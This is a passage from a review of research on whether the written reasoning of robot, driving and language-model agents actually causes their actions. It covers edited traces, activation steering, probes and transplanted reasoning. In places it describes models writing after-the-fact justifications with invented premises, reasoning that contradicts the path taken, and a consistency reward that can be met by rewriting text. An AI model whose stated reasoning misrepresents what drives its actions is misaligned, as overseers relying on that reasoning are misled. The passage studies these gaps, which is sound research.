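With a margin m of 0.3, for example, a prediction at a distance of 0.1 would receive a penalty of 0.04, and one at 0.3 or more would receive none. This teaches the policy to depart from the demonstrated movement when the trace contradicts it, but not to make the movement the false trace describes, because the training data contain no demonstration of that movement. A later change in the policy's actions would therefore show that the trace affects them, but not necessarily that the policy follows the trace.

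The strongest improvements are in task success. RoboLab-120 tests robots on 120 simulated tasks, each with a vague, a default and a specific instruction:

| Policy | Vague | Default | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 15.2% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| π0.5 with ARC | 45.1% | 45.3% | 45.0% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 20.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Cosmos3-Nano with ARC | 44.9% | 48.8% | 51.2% |

On real robots, ARC raised π0.5's success rate by 82.2 percentage points on tasks that required the robot to work out unstated goals or missing steps. Each policy had three attempts per task.

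The gain in these comparisons could come from the traces, from the ARC policies' additional training, or from both. While the policies acted, a separate model, Qwen3.6-35B, wrote their traces from the current camera images. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used this larger model because the robots' own language components wrote less reliable traces.

The results for vague instructions suggest that the traces matter at run time. Ordinary π0.5 lost almost half its successes when the instruction became vague, while the ARC version lost none. The external model probably supplied the missing detail, although the ARC version's policy might also have learned during training to interpret vague requests by itself. Replacing the trace writer with other vision-language models made little difference. This could mean they all wrote good traces, or the policy didn't depend much on the exact text.

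ARC's result is compatible with TacitVLA's because Lu and colleagues tested text that a policy wrote from its own observations, whereas ARC's traces come from a larger model that can recognise things the controller misses. The larger model has more to contribute at run time, and its text can redirect the robot when the scene changes. To measure how much of ARC's success depends on this run-time guidance, researchers could give the finished policy a blank trace or one written for a different task, as *CoTinyVLA* did. ARC's main ablations instead compare trace writers, trace formats and training methods.

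## Self-driving models: whether the trajectory follows the written reasoning

Driving VLAs usually generate their reasoning from the same camera images they use to steer, so their text, like TacitVLA's, seldom contains anything the rest of the model couldn't get from the images. Developers still present the text as the reason for the car's behaviour, and a passenger who reads that the car is slowing for a pedestrian will assume that it would not have slowed otherwise.

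### How the text can reach the path

A driving VLA receives recent camera images, a record of the car's own motion and sometimes a navigation instruction. It writes its reasoning and then outputs a *trajectory*, a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. Manalu and colleagues tested four models in which the text reaches the trajectory by different routes:

| Model | What it writes | How the text can affect the path |
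|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Structured step-by-step reasoning | The same language model goes on to predict the path, piece by piece, after the text |
| ORION | Several rounds of questions and answers | A separate planner receives one vector from the language model |
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 | One sentence linking a decision to its cause | An action expert reads the language model's internal vectors |

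A typical sentence from one of NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then produces a path. Like GR00T's action expert, Alpamayo's starts with random numbers, which it refines into the acceleration and curvature values that determine the path. In every layer, it can draw on the vectors that the language model stored for the images, the car's recent motion, the prompt and the sentence.

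The action expert therefore receives stored vectors rather than the words themselves, and the vector for "truck" may also contain information from the images. Kim and colleagues estimated which parts of Alpamayo-1.5's language model matter most for writing the reasoning and which matter most for the trajectory. The two rankings agreed poorly through much of the network, even at the positions of the written sentence. A model could lose some of its ability to write a good reason without losing what its action expert needs, or the reverse.

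### Retraining without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether reasoning improves driving. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 examples from recordings of human drivers. For each example, GPT-4.1 received details of the scene and the path the driver took, then wrote an explanation of that path. They trained several copies of a vision-language model on the dataset, leaving out different kinds of information. "Driving data" in the table means a text description of the car's current state, past motion and navigation goal.

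| Information used in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, driving data and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images and driving data | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Driving data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images, reasoning and driving data without past motion | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. In the closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its plans while other road users repeat their recorded movements.

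Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference, but leaving out the driving data made a large one. Song and colleagues propose that these models plan mainly from the driving data and that their reasoning is a by-product that doesn't cause the plan. They call this the *reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis*.

The third row is a reason for some caution, because a model given no images did as well as the others. It could apparently score highly by continuing the car's past motion towards its goal, which leaves little room for reasoning about the scene to improve results on this test.

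As Manalu and colleagues object, this comparison also can't show whether a finished model uses its written reasoning. One commuter may obey a navigation app at every junction, even when it's wrong, while a colleague who learned the route from a map arrives just as punctually.

Song and colleagues came closer to an answer by replacing a trained model's stated decision with an incompatible one from another scenario, then letting the model produce a path. Its open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. Small changes in the path could have left the score unchanged, but a model that fully followed the wrong decisions would surely have lost more.

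They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a past drift to the left became a drift to the right, and the planned manoeuvre changed direction too. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasoning for the original direction and then planned a path the other way. This is strong evidence that the recorded motion overrode the text.

The model's attention is harder to interpret. In the final layer, 27% of the attention during planning went to the driving data, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. A model can evidently attend this much to its reasoning even when the decision stated there hardly affects the outcome.

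### Editing the text of finished models

Manalu and colleagues edited the written reasoning of four released models and measured how far the trajectory moved. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with filler, or changed its meaning in one of three ways. A swap inserted the decision from another scene, and the other two edits reversed the decision. In the *rewrite*, a language model freely reworded the decision to reverse it, for example turning a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right. In the *negation*, a fixed template contradicted it. If the car was stopping for a pedestrian, the negated text read that the path was clear and the car should keep its speed.

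Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 3.28 metres. For each edit, the table gives the effect minus that of a paraphrase, as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras for the same model and dataset.

| Edit | AutoVLA, DriveLM | ORION, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 19% | 7% | 26% | 7% | 0% |
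| Filler | 17% | 8% | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Rewrite | 8% | −1% | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Negation | 1% | 4% | 1% | 3% | 18% |
| Swap | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to any change in meaning. Of the three ways of changing the decision in AutoVLA's text, only the free rewrite moved its path much, though all three should have if the model were following that decision. The same is true of Alpamayo-R1. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning.

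Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text changed its trajectory hardly more than paraphrasing the text did, but changing the text's meaning had a clear effect. The text probably repeats what the model can usually work out from the images, so removing it makes little difference, while a false sentence still changes the path. An experimenter who had only deleted the text might have concluded that the model ignored it.

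The blanked-camera effect is a useful common scale, but a figure such as 19% doesn't show what fraction of the edited instructions the model carried out, because fully following an edit would move the path further for some edits than for others. Suppose a car should pass half a metre to the left of its usual line, and an edit tells it to pass half a metre to the right. Fully following that edit would move the path by at most one metre, or about 30% of Alpamayo-1.5's blanked-camera effect. For an edit that changed "stop" to "keep your speed", the movement could be more than 100% of that effect. The percentages therefore show only that the cameras matter more than the text.

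Manalu and colleagues measured only the path's distance from the original path, so their results also don't show whether it moved in the direction the new text described.

### Agreement and influence come apart

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited paths matched their text. They selected scenes in which the text committed the car to the left or right, and recorded which side the path ended on.

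| Model and dataset | Paths ending on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's trajectory usually followed the direction stated in its written reasoning, but changing the meaning of that reasoning barely changed the trajectory. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory responded more to changes in meaning, but its stated direction predicted where the path ended no better than chance.

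Like the label in the warehouse example, AutoVLA's driving instruction may have determined both the written reasoning and the trajectory. An instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left.

Alpamayo-1.5's result looks stranger, but the test may understate how often its text and path agree, because a text can influence a path without determining which side it ends on. Suppose a road bends three metres to the left over the length of the path, and the text makes the car pass half a metre further right to avoid a truck. The path still ends 2.5 metres to the left, so the test would count a contradiction even though the car did what the text described. Alpamayo's sentences often describe small nudges like this, while the seven metres between AutoVLA's endpoints suggest that many of AutoVLA's scenes involved turns.

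Road bends don't explain every mismatch. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed the object named in a model's reasoning, such as a stopped truck, and reran the model. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the reasoning did respond to the scene. But the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre in the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge right to a nudge left, while its path stayed about the same.

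### A conflicting result for Alpamayo-1.5

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect of the reasoning on Alpamayo-1.5's path. They used a scene in which the car was accelerating straight through a green light, and replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives: be cautious because a pedestrian is approaching, brake hard for a red light, accelerate, turn left, or turn right. The five paths were nearly identical, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's past motion from the model.

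The five texts also had no effect on the paths of OpenREAD, another driving model, while it had images. When the researchers hid the images, the paths began to differ from text to text, and they differed more when the researchers also removed the motion record. This is consistent with the model using its text as a fallback.

Manalu and colleagues' result for Alpamayo-1.5 seems to contradict this, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Most importantly, Chembu and colleagues tested a single scene, while Manalu and colleagues tested 349 events. If a rewritten decision moved the path by 3.2 metres in one scene out of five and not at all in the others, the average would be the 0.64 metres that Manalu and colleagues found, but a test of one randomly chosen scene would have an 80% chance of showing no effect.

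The measurements also differ. Chembu and colleagues judged by eye whether the plotted paths fanned out. This check would reveal an emergency stop or a full turn but could miss a shift of half a metre. Their result is therefore good evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 didn't follow the text in that scene, but weaker evidence that the text had no influence.

The kind of data may also have mattered. Chembu and colleagues took their scene from nuScenes, whereas Manalu and colleagues chose PhysicalAI-AV because it supplies images and motion in Alpamayo's own input format. A model may weigh its inputs differently on unfamiliar data. An open junction with a green light is also an easy scene, because the images leave little doubt about what to do.

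None of this fully explains why the text had no effect when the model had neither images nor past motion. Without those inputs, even a weak influence should have become visible, as it did for OpenREAD. Perhaps Alpamayo-1.5's action expert can't use text without the inputs that normally accompany it. The replacement text may also never have reached the action expert, which would also produce five identical paths. This can't have happened throughout Manalu and colleagues' experiment, because their edits moved the path.

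A larger test in *CausalDriveBench* had more mixed results. Chembu and colleagues added hypothetical scene changes to the prompt, such as a light turning red, and compared the resulting paths with 1,000 reference paths. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed essentially the same in 34% of cases and changed appropriately in only 17%. The remaining changes might reflect a poor response to the text, but most of these prompts also asked for an unusual kind of path, one that reconstructed the recent past, which could have altered the output by itself.

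In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested several models on rare situations such as accidents and road closures. They either removed the reasoning or garbled it by making the model choose its words more and more randomly. Garbling it had only a weak effect on planning, and removing it helped some models and hurt others. This fits a weak influence that varies between models better than no influence or planning that strictly follows the reasoning.

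### Did reinforcement learning strengthen the link?

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, and Alpamayo-R1 to only one. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two models share an architecture and differ only in their final training. R1 learned from examples alone, while 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour outputs that earn a high reward.

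The reward is a plausible cause. According to Chembu and colleagues, NVIDIA's method rewards the model for good reasoning, a good trajectory and consistency between the two. If the text describes a stop but the trajectory continues, the model loses reward, so training can make the trajectory depend more on the text.

However, the model can also avoid the loss by writing text that better describes the path it would have taken anyway. This would increase agreement without giving the text any more influence. The direction test shows no increase in agreement (46% for Alpamayo-1.5 and 49% for R1), but it may be too crude to detect one.

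The two models also differ in more than reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* lists other additions to Alpamayo-1.5, including navigation guidance, support for different numbers of cameras and question answering. Navigation guidance is an especially likely alternative explanation, since training a model to follow instructions such as "turn left" could also make its path more sensitive to other text. Comparing only two models can't separate these causes. A better test would train two copies of one model that differed only in the consistency reward, then edit the written reasoning of both.

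Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically strengthen the link between reasoning and trajectory. Song and colleagues applied it to their DriveMind model, rewarding accurate positions, accurate speeds and correct formatting, but not consistency. The scores fell slightly, and this was the model whose paths contradicted its reasoning when they mirrored the car's past motion. A model can earn these rewards by extrapolating the car's past motion, whatever reasoning it writes.

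Rewarding consistency may also weaken causal reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5 correctly answered 37% of *CausalDriveBench*'s questions about causes in driving scenes, below the roughly 46% expected from random guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the same family as its language component, scored 71%. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward tied Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning to explanations of ordinary driving, so it handled unusual questions badly. They base this on three models with different rewards and didn't retrain any of them, so it remains a guess. OpenREAD, which was rewarded separately for its answers and its path, scored only two percentage points below its parent model.

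### When weak dependence does harm

If the cameras clearly show a red light, a driving model can brake correctly without using the sentence it wrote about the light. In that case, weak dependence on the text is no worse for safety than a human driver braking before putting the reason into words. The text may already have helped the model learn during training, as with TacitVLA. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, suggests that text may be most useful as a training aid that the finished model no longer has to write out.

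This defence fails in the tests by Wagner and colleagues, who extracted the steering and acceleration decisions from each model's reasoning and compared them with its path. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched every stated decision in only 16% of scenarios, and AutoVLA's in 29%. AutoVLA's 29% is far below its 93% in the direction test, partly because Wagner and colleagues required several decisions to match, including changes of speed, and used more unusual scenes.

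When the text and the path disagreed, the text usually described the better action. One model wrote that the right side of the lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer slightly left, but its path continued straight at the same speed. Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of a car's motion to convert such stated decisions into paths, and the new paths typically scored higher than the originals. The images had therefore given the model enough information to find a better action than the one its path followed.

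The score, which rates a planned path against several acceptable and unacceptable manoeuvres, is an approximation. Its correlation with results from a full driving simulation was 0.59. Some of the gain might also come from the motion model producing smoother paths than a VLA. Even so, the finding makes it hard to argue that these models ignore their text only when it wouldn't help.

Making the trajectory follow the written reasoning more closely would not always be safer, because the reasoning can be wrong. Suppose that in ordinary scenes the reasoning is right 90% of the time and the trajectory 98%, but in rare scenes the reasoning is right 60% of the time and the trajectory 40%. A car that always followed its reasoning would do better in rare scenes but worse in ordinary ones, which make up most of its driving. To avoid that loss, it would need a way to detect which kind of scene it was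 in.

Because the trajectory depends only weakly on the written reasoning, editing that reasoning also gives limited control over the car. Suppose a supervising program detects a hazard and changes "proceed" to "stop" in the text. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes firmly, after three seconds it will be about 20 metres behind where it would have been without braking. The most effective edits in Manalu and colleagues' experiment moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of about two metres more than a paraphrase did. That average includes edits that called for only a small sideways shift, so it doesn't measure how the path changes when the text is changed to "stop". But these experiments give no evidence that editing the text would reliably stop the car.

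## Language-model agents: stated reasoning and chosen action

Most of the robots and driving models described so far pass their text to a separate component that produces the movement. In a language-model agent, such as a program that searches the web or edits code, one network writes the reasoning and then the action, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. "Planner" and "policy" therefore name two uses of the same weights. The network acts as the policy when it chooses an action a directly from the situation x, using π(a | x). It acts as the planner when it writes reasoning c, and then chooses its action using π(a | x, c).

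The same weights can behave very differently depending on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given moment in a group conversation. When it answered directly, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. When it reasoned first, that share fell to 23.2%, but it missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%.

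Reasoning can change what a language-model agent does, but the action may still not follow the reasoning's conclusion. The network's internal state may also make one action more likely before the network writes anything. That early bias could produce both the text and the action, just as a parcel's label produced both the plan and the movement in the warehouse example.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

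Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the knowing-doing gap with a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons whose average rewards it doesn't know. It must divide its presses between the best button so far and others that might be better. A standard rule, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent presses it more. Untried buttons get the largest bonus, so an agent following the rule tries every button early on.

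The researchers instructed Gemma2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB rule, compute the scores and act on them. Over 64 games of 50 presses, its scores pointed to the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the "greedy" choice, the best button it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction).

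By these definitions, the greedy choice and the right choice are the same once the agent has tried every button. The greedy mistakes therefore happened while some buttons were still untried. The model gave an untried button the highest score but pressed one it had already tried. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB.

The experiment doesn't show whether the models made their mistakes in the reasoning or in the choice of action. Schmied and colleagues counted the reasoning as correct if the highest computed score belonged to the right button. A model could compute every score correctly, name the wrong button in its last sentence, and press it. The action would then match the stated conclusion, and the mistake would be in the last step of the reasoning.

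Writing out reasoning made the models explore more. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, models that answered directly tried about a quarter of the buttons, while the 27-billion-parameter model tried 65% when it reasoned.

Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The models wrote their own reasoning, and training reinforced both reasoning and actions according to the rewards from the buttons they pressed. Both models came closer to the best possible total reward. The smaller one also explored more, and a one-point bonus for each untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. Training can apparently weaken the habit behind the gap, but the evidence that the gap itself narrowed is only indirect, because the researchers had measured it in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train.

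Written reasoning mattered during this training. Without it, the smallest model barely reached the level its untrained version achieved with reasoning. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate UCB's choices, it did about as well as UCB with or without written reasoning. Like MuZero's policy, it could learn to reproduce a planner's choices without running the planner.

### What the gap costs

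In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested four models newer than Gemma2 on a task longer than the bandit games. Each model managed stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, affect costs. The model sees only indirect signs of them, such as how long ships wait for a berth, and must explain each weekly order in writing. Another language model checks which of the conditions the explanation names.

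Deb and Krishnan compare each agent's total cost with the costs of two other policies. The simple rule orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores all the signs. The *oracle* receives the same observations as the agent, uses them to update the probability of each hidden condition, and picks the cheapest of a few possible actions across about 200 sampled futures. The agent's skill is

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of oracle).

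In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 of a possible $2,169, a skill of 0.26. An oracle that could see the hidden conditions would have saved more, but the agent's shortfall would then have partly reflected information it never had.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
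| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |

All four models named most problems, usually in the week the problems began. DeepSeek and Grok named them slightly sooner than the other two, but on average they spent more than a rule that did not respond to any signs of trouble.

Deb and Krishnan also report that, in scenarios with long disruptions, models ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem. This rate is a poor measure of failure to act, because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to handle. Across all scenarios, Claude ran out of stock in 34% of the weeks when it identified a problem but only 19% of the weeks when it missed one. A stockout can also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

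Naming a problem is also much easier than working out what to order. In one scenario, Claude had held no stock for two weeks while 104 units were in transit and the port was congested. It wrote that ordering more would add to an already oversized pipeline, and ordered nothing. Claude had counted the delayed goods as if they would soon be available. Its action matched its reasoning, so a tighter link between the two would not have helped.

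GPT-5.4 came closer to a real knowing-doing gap. Its explanations mentioned sharp rises in freight prices, but in 87% of the scenarios with such a rise, it never used its option to fix the price in advance.

The oracle also uses the simulation's true probabilities, such as how likely congestion is to continue, while the models received only a general description. Some of the shortfall may therefore still come from this missing information.

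### Judging that a tool is needed and calling it

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, compared judgement and action more directly. They gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some tasks needed an outside tool, such as one for checking today's weather, some needed none, and some combined both kinds of work. In one test, the model had to name the tools it would need without doing the task. In another, it did the task and could call any tools.

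A model can judge correctly and act wrongly, or judge wrongly and act correctly. Li and colleagues subtract the second share from the first to get a *directional gap*. On tasks that needed a tool, this gap was 43.9 − 1.3 = 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, and only 2.0 points for its thinking version, which reasons before it answers. The other tasks show a less favourable picture:

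| Tasks | Right judgement, wrong action: ordinary | Right judgement, wrong action: thinking | Directional gap: ordinary | Directional gap: thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | 43.9% | 4.3% | +42.6 | +2.0 |
| Mixed | 3.8% | 4.2% | −4.4 | −9.2 |
| No tool needed | 1.8% | 19.9% | −37.2 | +6.3 |

The thinking version nearly always called a tool when it needed one. When it didn't need one, it often judged this correctly in the first test but called one anyway in the second. A model that simply called tools more often would show the same pattern, so the fall from 42.6 to 2.0 is weak evidence that reasoning made actions follow judgements.

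A small directional gap can also hide many failures, because the gap is the difference between the rates of two kinds of mismatch. GPT-4o's gap on the mixed tasks was zero because each kind made up 4.9% of cases, but both its judgement and its action were wrong in 89% of cases.

Reasoning does not reliably close the gap in other models either. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it answers, had a gap of 44.5 points on tasks that needed a tool. In 45.5% of the cases that required no tool, GPT-5.5 correctly judged that it needed none but used one. This error may be fairly harmless, since a cautious agent might check an answer it is already fairly sure of. The judgement also came from a separate test, so GPT-5.5 had not necessarily written it down before acting.

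### Reading a decision before the reasoning starts

Other researchers look inside the network to find out when it settles on an action. At each token, every layer of the network produces an *activation*, a list of numbers h. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from a weighted sum of these numbers. To predict whether a model will call a tool, it computes

P(tool call) = σ(w · h),

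where σ converts the sum into a probability. Researchers choose the weights w using some examples and test the probe on others. They often report its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen case with a tool call above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues probed two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of tool-use tasks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and task set, and above 0.95 in three. The scores dipped early in the reasoning and were close to 1 at the end.

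The probe decoded the same decision before the reasoning as at the end of it over 80% of the time. Like the two-response experiments with people, this suggests that the final choice is usually the initial one. Where the two differed, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early probe may have been wrong.

A successful probe shows that something in the activations predicts the decision. *Activation steering* tests whether changing the activations changes the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before tool calls (μ₊) and before other responses (μ₋), and added a multiple of the difference while the model ran:

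h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋).

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The paper's abstract says that steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and task set. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the results were as follows, with 100 cases behind each figure:

| Model and tasks | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
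|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the network.

When steering flipped a decision, the models often wrote a justification for the new one. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it noted the same problem but then justified treating the volume tool as a way to play the song, and set the volume to 100.

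Two other language models classified these texts. They agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53, the reasoning relied on invented facts or assumptions, and in the other five it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. When steering prevented a call, the reasoning was more likely to include long hesitation or a change of direction partway through.

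This looks like the after-the-fact reasoning that Haidt described in people. But Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model both before and while it wrote, so the steering may have changed the text, which may then have led to the new action. This possibility is supported by the finding that the strongest steering flipped 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on, but only 18% to 29% with reasoning off.

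In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered models, mainly Qwen3-4B, towards emotions such as fear. On many tasks, the steering had little effect on decisions unless the model reasoned first. To test whether steering can change a decision without changing the written reasoning, researchers could insert the reasoning from an unsteered run into a steered one and check whether the decision still changes.

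### Why an early signal doesn't make the reasoning idle

A probe may predict a decision because the problem largely determines what the decision will be. A teacher who sees "17 × 23" on a test can predict that a good student will write 391, but the student still has to do the multiplication. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so a probe could do well on them just by detecting an empty list.

Even when the network leans toward an answer early, the reasoning may still be able to override it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this with five open Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When the models were asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, probes predicted the final answer before any reasoning with an AUROC of at least 0.988 in every model.

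The researchers then replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with dots, which changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model flipped more than half of its anachronism answers. The models didn't need their reasoning to answer these questions, yet they usually followed misleading reasoning. Similarly, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text hardly affected its path, but changing the text's meaning did.

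The early signal was weakest on logic problems, where reasoning helped most. The probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on these problems, and reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. Reasoning made almost no difference to that model's accuracy on the anachronism questions.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models towards wrong answers. Sometimes a model invented a premise to support the new answer, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, it wrote only true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. The second kind of error is better evidence that an internal bias can affect the answer without acting through the written reasoning, because in the first kind the invented premise may have helped cause the answer.

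### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent found little sign of an early decision when Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether to speak. Their probe's AUROC was 0.66 before the reasoning began, hardly better than the 0.63 they got from the conversation's text alone. It stayed close to that baseline through most of the reasoning, then rose sharply to 0.98 near the end.

In a version of the model trained to decide directly, without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997. The method can therefore detect an early decision when there is one, so its failure to find one in the reasoning version is more convincing evidence that the reasoning version had not already decided.

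The late rise is harder to interpret because, by the end of the reasoning, the activations contain information about the text just written. The probe may simply be detecting the conclusion stated there. Mendi and Bent therefore changed the reasoning as well. Cutting it off partway altered many decisions, but replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length altered even more. Much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format, which made the model speak at almost every opportunity again. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with its full reasoning. This effect was modest but statistically reliable, so the content of the reasoning also mattered.

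The researchers also tried to train the model to depend more on its reasoning. A correct decision earned a larger reward if completing the reasoning changed the decision the model would have made partway through. The model's dependence on its reasoning did not measurably increase. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model could earn the bonus by relying on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever it contained.

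Differences between the tasks could explain why Esakkiraja and colleagues found a strong early signal and Mendi and Bent did not. Whether a tool fits a request is often obvious from the prompt. Qwen3-8B has no comparable first answer about when to speak, because without reasoning it speaks almost every time. The main tool-use results also lack a text-only baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the early signal came from the prompt. The choice of model seems less likely to explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B belong to the same family.

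### Transplanted reasoning

Changing a model's reasoning and observing the action that follows avoids some of the problems with probes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a small grid to reach a goal, collecting a key and passing through a locked door on the way. At each step, it saw the whole map, reasoned, and moved in one of four directions.

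Okcu and colleagues first interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose. In the first tenth of the reasoning, it gave its eventual choice an average probability of 0.35, where guessing would give 0.25. In the last quarter, the average was 0.92. The preferred direction changed about six times before it settled, typically halfway through, so the decision formed during the reasoning. When the text explicitly announced a decision, the forced choice had almost always settled already, a median of 523 tokens earlier.

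They then combined the map from one step with part of the reasoning from another step, at which the model had chosen a different direction. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the direction that matched the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they transplanted. The direction it had originally chosen for the map got only 0.13 to 0.17. The transplanted reasoning thus influenced the model's choice more than the map did. Most of the driving models hardly responded to this kind of swap.

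Even one added sentence could redirect the model. The researchers inserted a claim that its second-favourite direction was correct:

| Probability of the eventual choice before the insertion | Switched to the inserted direction |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred direction only 9.6% of the time. A supervisor that could edit the model's reasoning would therefore have considerable control over its next move, but less once the model had nearly settled on one.

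The model made these forced choices immediately after the edit. With further reasoning, it might have corrected the mismatch between the text and the map. The transplants show that reasoning can determine the action, but not that the model needed its usual reasoning to choose as it did.

Steering worked much less well here than in the tool-use experiments. Okcu and colleagues pushed the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning towards a chosen direction, and the model switched to it in 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they pushed in a random direction. Replacing those activations entirely with ones from another decision redirected the model in 20.8% of cases. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the writing, which gave the steering time to change the text and may explain why it was so much more effective.

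The grid experiment also produced three clear knowing-doing gaps, in which the model moved in a direction even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that a wall blocked that direction. Okcu and colleagues estimate that reasoning generally brought actions closer to what the model's activations indicated about its situation. This is weak evidence, because the estimate depends on a model of the agent's preferences that predicted only 29% of its actions before reasoning and 45% after.

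### Evidence from larger models

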